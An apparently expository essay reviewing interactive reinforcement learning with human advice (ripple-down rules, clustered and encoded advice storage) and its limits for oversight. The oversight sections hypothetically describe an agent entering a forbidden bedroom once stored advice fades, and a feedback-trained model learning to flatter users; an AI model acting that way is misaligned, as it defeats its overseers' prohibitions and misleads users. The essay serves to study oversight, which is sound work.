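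The group used ripple-down rules, a decision tree of if-then rules that gains one exception each time a person corrects it. Richards (2009) explains in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that researchers developed the method because medium and large rule-based systems were hard to maintain. Earlier approaches relied on specialists to produce a complete model at the start.

Each node in the tree holds a rule, a conclusion and a cornerstone case, which is the state that led the adviser to write the rule. Each node also has one branch for states where the rule is true and another for states where it is false. The agent follows the branches down and uses the conclusion of the last rule that was true.

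In the mountain car, the tree starts with a rule that is always true and whose conclusion is "explore", meaning that the agent makes its own choice. Suppose the car is at position −0.5 with a velocity of +0.02, and the agent intends to accelerate left. The adviser disagrees and writes "if velocity is above 0, go right". Because the starting rule is true, the new one goes on its true branch, with (−0.5, +0.02) as its cornerstone case. Later the car is at −0.7 with a velocity of −0.03. The new rule is false here, so the agent explores and picks right. The adviser adds "if velocity is 0 or below, go left", which goes on the false branch of the first rule. The tree is now complete:

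- Always: explore
  - If true, check whether velocity is above 0: go right
    - If false, check whether velocity is 0 or below: go left

The cornerstone case helps the adviser correct a rule that was too broad. Suppose the adviser wrote "if position is below −0.4, go right" when the car was at position −0.5 with a velocity of +0.02. When the car returns to −0.5 with a velocity of −0.03, the rule still applies, but going right is now wrong. The program shows the adviser the current state beside the cornerstone case, and only the velocity differs. The adviser can then add "if velocity is below 0, go left" as an exception on the true branch of the first rule. They only have to explain how the two states differ, without knowing the rest of the tree.

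### Did this idea come from Dazeley?

Dazeley had worked on ripple-down rules before, with Kang, in *Generalising Symbolic Knowledge in Online Classification and Prediction*. They credit the method to Compton and Jansen's work in 1988. They extended a later version, which allows several conclusions at once, by adding a neural network that learns from the patterns of rules that apply to each case. An expert supplies the rules, and the network learns relationships that experts find hard to state.

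Similarly, the rule-based agent stores the adviser's knowledge in a tree and what it learns by itself in a separate table of Q-values. Dazeley and Kang also tested their system with simulated experts. Dazeley may have brought the method to the group, but the 2021 paper doesn't say who proposed using it. It cites Kang, Compton and others for the method, and none of Dazeley's own work on the subject.

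### Two rules against 254 recommendations

In the mountain car, an agent advised state by state needed 254 recommendations on average, while one advised by rules needed 2. Both learned about equally fast. The group also limited the advisers' knowledge to parts of the valley:

| States the adviser knows | Recommendations | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| All | 254 | 2 |
| Left slope | 227 | 3 |
| Lower half of the left slope | 139 | 3 |
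| A few at the bottom | 45 | 3 |

The second test was a driving task. A simulated car earns its current speed as a reward at every step and loses 100 points for a collision. It has eight sensors, each detecting whether there is an obstacle at one position, and nine possible speeds. With five actions, this gives 2⁸ × 9 × 5 = 11,520 pairings of state and action. The adviser's two rules were to turn left if an obstacle is on the right and right if one is on the left. These rules help to avoid crashes but aren't always best, because the fastest route sometimes passes close to an obstacle. State-by-state advice took 232 recommendations and the rules took 2. The agents given each kind of advice performed about equally well, and both did better than an unassisted agent.

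These counts are plausible, but several of the percentages beside them can't be right. The paper gives 254 recommendations as less than 0.01% of steps, which would require more than 2.5 million steps, five times as many as 500 full episodes contain. In the earlier experiment, the percentages for the realistic and pessimistic recommenders (0.01% for 255 pieces of advice and 0.38% for 63) look swapped.

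But the counts don't measure how much work rules would save a person, because no human wrote any. The researchers gave each simulated user a finished tree, and it handed over the rules one at a time, so an adviser that needed 2 rules was one whose tree contained 2 rules. Bignold and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the time or thought involved, and that a rule probably takes more of both than a single recommendation. They cite earlier research suggesting that people find ripple-down rules easier to build than other decision trees, but this doesn't show whether a novice could write one while watching a moving car. A mistake in a rule would also do more harm, because a rule with left and right reversed could affect half of the 400 states, while a wrong recommendation affects only one.

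Agents whose advisers knew only a few states at the bottom of the valley did worse than agents with no advice, whether the advisers gave rules or recommendations, and even though the rules were correct for those states. The group suggests that stored advice faded too slowly, but this is hard to reconcile with the stated rate of 5% per episode. By episode 100, the agent would follow stored advice less than 0.5% of the time on the slower interpretation of that rate, and never on the faster one. The results run for 250 episodes, so a lasting disadvantage needs another explanation.

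### Advice for similar states

Looking up stored advice works in the mountain car task because it has only 400 states, so the same ones keep coming up. A robot that sees through a camera may never receive exactly the same image twice. Rules avoid this problem, but someone has to describe the relevant states in words. Broad-persistent advising groups similar states automatically and stores advice for each group.

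Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley introduced the method in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) and published a revised version in *Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They used k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is close to the centre of its own cluster. When the adviser recommends an action, the agent stores it for the current state's cluster. It can then reuse the action in any other state in that cluster, with a probability that starts at 80%, as before.

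One test was cart-pole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right and earns a point for every step the pole stays up. In the other, a simulated robot had to cross a room without hitting anything, choosing its moves from an overhead image of 64 × 64 pixels. With the realistic recommender, average reward rose from 178.9 to 183.65 in cart-pole and from 451 to 616 with the robot, a substantial gain of 37%. The adviser saved no effort in either task. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately kept the adviser giving advice at the same rate, and the cart-pole adviser gave 41,832 recommendations with storage and 40,976 without it.

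The number of clusters is the obvious weakness. The researchers used three for cart-pole and four for the robot, so the robot's memory sorted every possible view of the room into four groups. They chose these numbers with the elbow method, which stops adding clusters once another would improve the fit only slightly. But images in a tight cluster can still require different actions. Two nearly identical views may require opposite turns if an obstacle is slightly to the left in one and slightly to the right in the other.

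Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that, with so few clusters, the agent should remember advice for only a few steps, and that keeping it longer could mislead the agent. Here the probability of reuse falls by 5% per step, not per episode, so it halves within about 14 steps even on the slower reading of that figure. Since the realistic recommender gives advice on nearly half of all steps, stored advice mainly fills short gaps between recommendations. This may well be useful, but the agent usually forgets the advice long before training ends.

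*Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Bignold and colleagues, 2022) groups the rules and the clusters under one name and reports better performance with far fewer interactions. The number of interactions fell in the mountain car and driving tests, where the adviser stopped repeating advice or gave rules, but not in the clustering experiments.

### Learning which states are alike

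Liang and Cruz (2026) replaced the clusters with a neural network in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*. The paper builds directly on the earlier method, though Dazeley is not an author.

The network, called an encoder, turns the last 16 states into a list of numbers. Liang and Cruz trained it to predict what an already trained teacher agent would do, so that situations calling for similar actions would get similar numbers. When the adviser is silent, the learner searches its memory for up to five situations that are similar enough to the present one. It takes a majority vote among their stored actions or, where actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint, averages them. If the stored actions differ too much, it ignores them.

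Liang and Cruz tested LSTM and Mamba encoders and counted how often each method reused stored advice. The pendulum task resembles cart-pole but allows pushes of any strength within a range. In the ant task, a four-legged robot learns to walk by controlling eight joints. A harder version hides part of the robot's velocity from it.

| Method | Cart-pole | Pendulum | Ant | Ant with hidden velocity |
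|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| LSTM encoder | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Mamba encoder | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

The first row confirms that storing advice for exact states is almost useless here. The others are harder to interpret, because frequent reuse isn't necessarily good. Clustering led to the most reuse in the ant task, where the elbow method chose only two clusters for a state described by 105 numbers. The encoders still gave better results early in training.

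Those gains did not always last. In the pendulum task, performance later declined, which Liang and Cruz attribute to averaging advice that no longer suited the situation. When they accepted looser matches in the ant task, the agent reused more advice and improved faster at first, but then failed to settle on a good policy. Results were also worse when the adviser's accuracy dropped from 100% to 90%, because the encoder finds advice given in a similar situation but doesn't check whether that advice was right. The realistic recommender from the human trial was 94.9% accurate, between those two levels.

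Liang and Cruz acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from training the encoder on the teacher's actions, which gives their method information that clustering lacks. The method also requires a teacher agent that can do the task fairly well before the new agent starts to learn. Without such a teacher, a person could still use clusters or write rules, but couldn't train this encoder.

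## What these methods give a person overseeing a learning agent

The group claims that its methods help agents learn faster and need less work from advisers. In their 2021 review, Bignold and colleagues describe the adviser's job as helping the agent reach its goal sooner. Oversight is a different job, because an overseer may need to change the goal, forbid an action or notice a fault. The group did not test its methods for oversight, so any conclusion about it is an inference from how the methods work.

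### Advice can't correct a wrong goal

Suppose the corridor robot's owner puts a baby's cot in cell 5 and wants the robot to stay out, but the reward for reaching cell 5 is still 1. Potential-based bonuses can't help, because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Whatever potentials the owner chooses, a robot in cell 4 still does better by entering cell 5 than by staying out. This guarantee normally protects the robot from badly designed bonuses, but here it prevents the owner from using bonuses to correct the robot's goal.

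Saying "go left" in cell 4 works as long as the owner is there to say it. But the reward hasn't changed, so once the advice stops, the robot can still discover that entering cell 5 earns points. An ordinary penalty would be more effective, because if the owner took off 2 points every time the robot entered, entering would be worth −1 and staying out would become the best policy.

However, the penalty would have to last, and Bignold and colleagues designed stored judgements to fade to zero so they could not permanently change which policy is best. Fading makes sense if the original reward is right, but it removes the kind of advice that could have corrected a wrong one.

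When developers train an agent from human preferences, the feedback defines the goal. Metz and colleagues point out that writing a valid reward function can be as hard as solving the task, and that there may be no true one for tasks that people judge by taste. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a language model whose developers recorded which responses users gave a "love" reaction and trained a second model to predict how likely a response was to get one. They then trained the language model to score highly on that prediction and on separate measures of helpfulness and safety. If users' reactions changed and the developers updated the predictor, the language model's goal would change too.

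Learning the reward from human feedback gives people more control over the goal, but it also makes their mistakes more serious. Users may prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, and the model would then learn to flatter. With a fixed reward, a careless or hostile adviser can mislead the agent for a while but can't permanently redirect it.

### Prohibitions shouldn't fade

Suppose a household robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its charger, and the shortest route goes through a bedroom. Someone tells it not to enter. Advice in the group's rule-based system has to recommend an action, so the instruction becomes "if you are at the bedroom door, turn away". The robot obeys and stores the rule, but it then becomes less likely to follow the rule over time, as with any other stored advice. If it comes to the door once per episode, it will ignore the rule and choose for itself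 on seven to nine of the next 16 visits, depending on how one reads the schedule for this decline.

With the settings from the mountain car test, the robot will probably choose to go in. All Q-values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.25, so turning away for the first time uses a step and lowers the value of that action to −0.25. The robot has never tried entering, so that action still has the higher value, zero. Each time the robot obeys the rule again, the value of turning away falls further. Once it does go in, it reaches the charger sooner, and the reward includes no penalty for breaking the rule.

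Bignold and colleagues let advice fade so that mistakes in it wouldn't trap the agent, and they expect the agent's own estimates to capture the value of good advice before it fades. This works for a hint such as "accelerate right", because following it gets the car up the hill sooner. It can't work for advice about the bedroom, because the reward is the same there as in any other room.

A designer could change the reward to penalize entering the bedroom, but only after thinking of the problem. Another solution is to store prohibitions separately from hints. The agent would choose an action as usual, check it against a list of forbidden actions and choose again if the action was on the list. The check would have to come after any random exploration, since in the group's pseudocode a random action can replace a recommended one. Prohibitions would stay on the list until a person removed them.

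The drawback is that mistaken prohibitions would stay too. A ban on entering cell 4 would keep the corridor robot from its charger forever, the kind of problem fading was meant to prevent. People would therefore need a way to inspect and change the list. Ripple-down rules might help, because a person could add an exception, such as allowing the robot into the bedroom when someone calls it, without deleting the ban.

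The 2021 review says that agents should never, or only rarely, violate safety constraints, and warns that an adviser might repeatedly send an agent into unsafe states. But the consequence it mentions is that the agent would take longer to learn. An overseer is concerned with the unsafe states themselves, so the list should also block advice that breaks a prohibition.

### Would anyone notice a fault?

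Bignold and colleagues estimate the time that stored advice saves by assuming that it depends directly on the number of interactions. But a person also needs time to decide that no advice is necessary. In the rule-based system, the agent shows the adviser its current state, the action it intends to take and whether that action came from stored advice or its own exploration. This information is useful to an overseer, but someone who checks it at every step saves only the effort of replying. Checking less would save far more time, at the risk of missing a fault. The simulated users checked everything without any time or effort, so the experiments can't show what a person would do.

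Fading adds to the problem because the agent asks for less and less help as it moves from stored advice to its own choices. The adviser may therefore stop watching just before the agent's behaviour changes.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people could tell if their feedback had improved an agent. The 280 participants in their analysis watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected any moves they disagreed with. After each of five rounds, a program picked the pre-trained policy that best matched the corrections so far. Most participants then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

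One group saw both policies on the board where they had just given feedback. Another saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most. When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, the first group chose correctly 42.0% of the time, worse than chance, and the second group 72.7%. Yet people who saw the same board again felt more strongly that they could see how their feedback had changed the agent. In a control group that received every update automatically, 35% of updates did not improve the agent's average score.

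These participants had examined the agent's moves closely enough to correct them, and many still missed the harm. Someone who gives two rules and then leaves might well do worse. Showing people where the old and new policies differ most seems to help, but the program found those boards using the correct scoring rule. An overseer who suspects the reward is wrong can't use it to choose the examples, and would need to look for the largest differences in behaviour instead.

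### What the 2021 review left open

In their review, Bignold and colleagues list several unsolved problems with advice. Late advice may become attached to the wrong state, correct advice may go out of date, and some advisers may deliberately try to sabotage the agent. They also warn that even a very small amount of incorrect advice can seriously harm learning. Fading limits the damage in all these cases, but it depends only on how much time has passed, so a sound warning disappears as quickly as a malicious one.

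Advisers may also disagree, and the review raises the question of how an agent should decide which of them to trust. The group's storage methods would settle many disagreements by the order in which people gave advice. When the agent stores advice state by state, it keeps the first advice it receives on a state and accepts no more. In a rule tree, a later adviser can override an earlier one by adding an exception. The review discusses keeping a separate model of each adviser, which could include a record of how reliable they are. That would help an agent choose between hints, but it wouldn't determine who has the right to forbid something. For example, a robot's owner should be able to keep it out of the bedroom even if a visitor knows a faster route through it.

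The review also suggests letting agents ask questions, though too many would annoy people. Asking could help with decisions the agent is unsure about, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake the agent was confident about.

Advice makes an agent's choices harder to explain, because the same move might come from a person, a stored rule, the agent's own Q-values or chance. Bignold and colleagues say better explanations would keep people informed about the agent's decisions and help establish accountability, which is the closest their review comes to discussing oversight.

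### Explaining what the agent is trying to do

In separate work on this problem, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) survey research on explaining learning agents and propose a framework for it. Their paper, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, reports no experiment and uses levels of explanation from Dazeley's earlier work. A zero-order explanation describes how the agent reacted to its input, and a first-order explanation describes its current goal. Higher levels cover what the agent predicts people will do and what it believes they expect of it.

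If the household robot enters the bedroom, a zero-order explanation might be that its sensors detected an open door. A first-order explanation would be that it was taking the quickest route to its charger. The second is more useful to the owner because it shows that the robot's goal doesn't account for the ban. Dazeley and colleagues report that most research on explaining AI is still at the zero-order level. They argue that reinforcement learning is a good basis for higher-level explanations, because each state results from an earlier action, and this sequence can connect a single choice to a long-term goal.

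### Letting a person's reaction change the agent's priorities

On his Future of Life Institute page, Dazeley describes safety as a trade-off between completing a task, avoiding harm to the surroundings and behaving predictably. He writes that a completely safe autonomous car would never go anywhere. In his work on multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent gets a separate reward for each aim, so it can balance them in different ways.

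In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) used this approach to let a person's reaction change an agent's priorities. A simulated robot has to collect rubbish from a living room and return home. It earns 50 points for finishing and loses 1 for each step. It also loses 50 points on a second score if it leaves a table out of place, and 50 on a third if it runs over a cat's tail. The researchers designed two rooms in which the robot had to do one or the other to finish the job.

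The robot first learns policies for different priorities. It has separate scores for the main task, the table and the cat. Each score has a threshold, and points above it don't count until the robot has compared its options on all three scores. Suppose a short route over the cat's tail earns 47 points for the main task, and a longer route that moves the table earns 35. If the task threshold is 35 and the other two are −50, the routes tie on every score, because each counts as 35 for the task and −50 for both the table and the cat. The robot then breaks the tie by taking the short route, which earns more for the task.

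If the user gets upset, the robot checks which harm has just occurred, apologises and raises the priority of avoiding it. With the cat's threshold at 0, the short route still scores −50 for the cat but the longer one now scores 0, so the robot takes the longer route next time. It can make this change without further training, and the new priority doesn't fade as stored advice does.

The results were mixed. In one room, with a simulated user who cared only about the cat, the robot went from always running over the cat's tail to never doing so in six of eight starting configurations. It displaced the table instead, which this user didn't mind. In the other room, with a user who cared only about the table, the robot often protected it by giving up on the rubbish. In four configurations, the share of episodes in which it left the table in place rose by 70 to 90 percentage points, but the share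 in which it finished the job fell by 70. Harland and colleagues consider giving up on the task desirable when the possible harm is serious. That is a sensible default for an overseer, but it sacrifices a lot when the only harm is a displaced table.

When a user in the first room cared about both the table and the cat, the robot ran over the cat's tail in every episode after the apology system was switched on. It apologised each time, 800 times in total. It had correctly identified the harm but had not learned a policy that avoided both problems. Waiting in place would have avoided both, and the robot sometimes did this in the other room.

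The robot's accuracy in deciding when to apologise also varied. For the user who cared only about the cat, the paper reports an average of 99% in one room and 9% in the other. The 99% average leaves out configurations with no apologies, but the 9% average counts them as zero. Excluding them raises the 9% to 18.5%, which is still poor.

With this method, an overseer's reaction can make avoiding harm more important to the agent than finishing the task, which ordinary advice doesn't do. But designers have to define every harm in advance. If none of them had thought of the bedroom, the owner's anger couldn't make the robot prioritise staying out of it. In the simulation, the user also noticed every harm it cared about, and the robot could read its reactions perfectly. A real owner might be out when the robot entered the bedroom, or be upset about something else. A later review of research on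 apologising machines, *AI Apology* (2024), describes the field as "still in its infancy".
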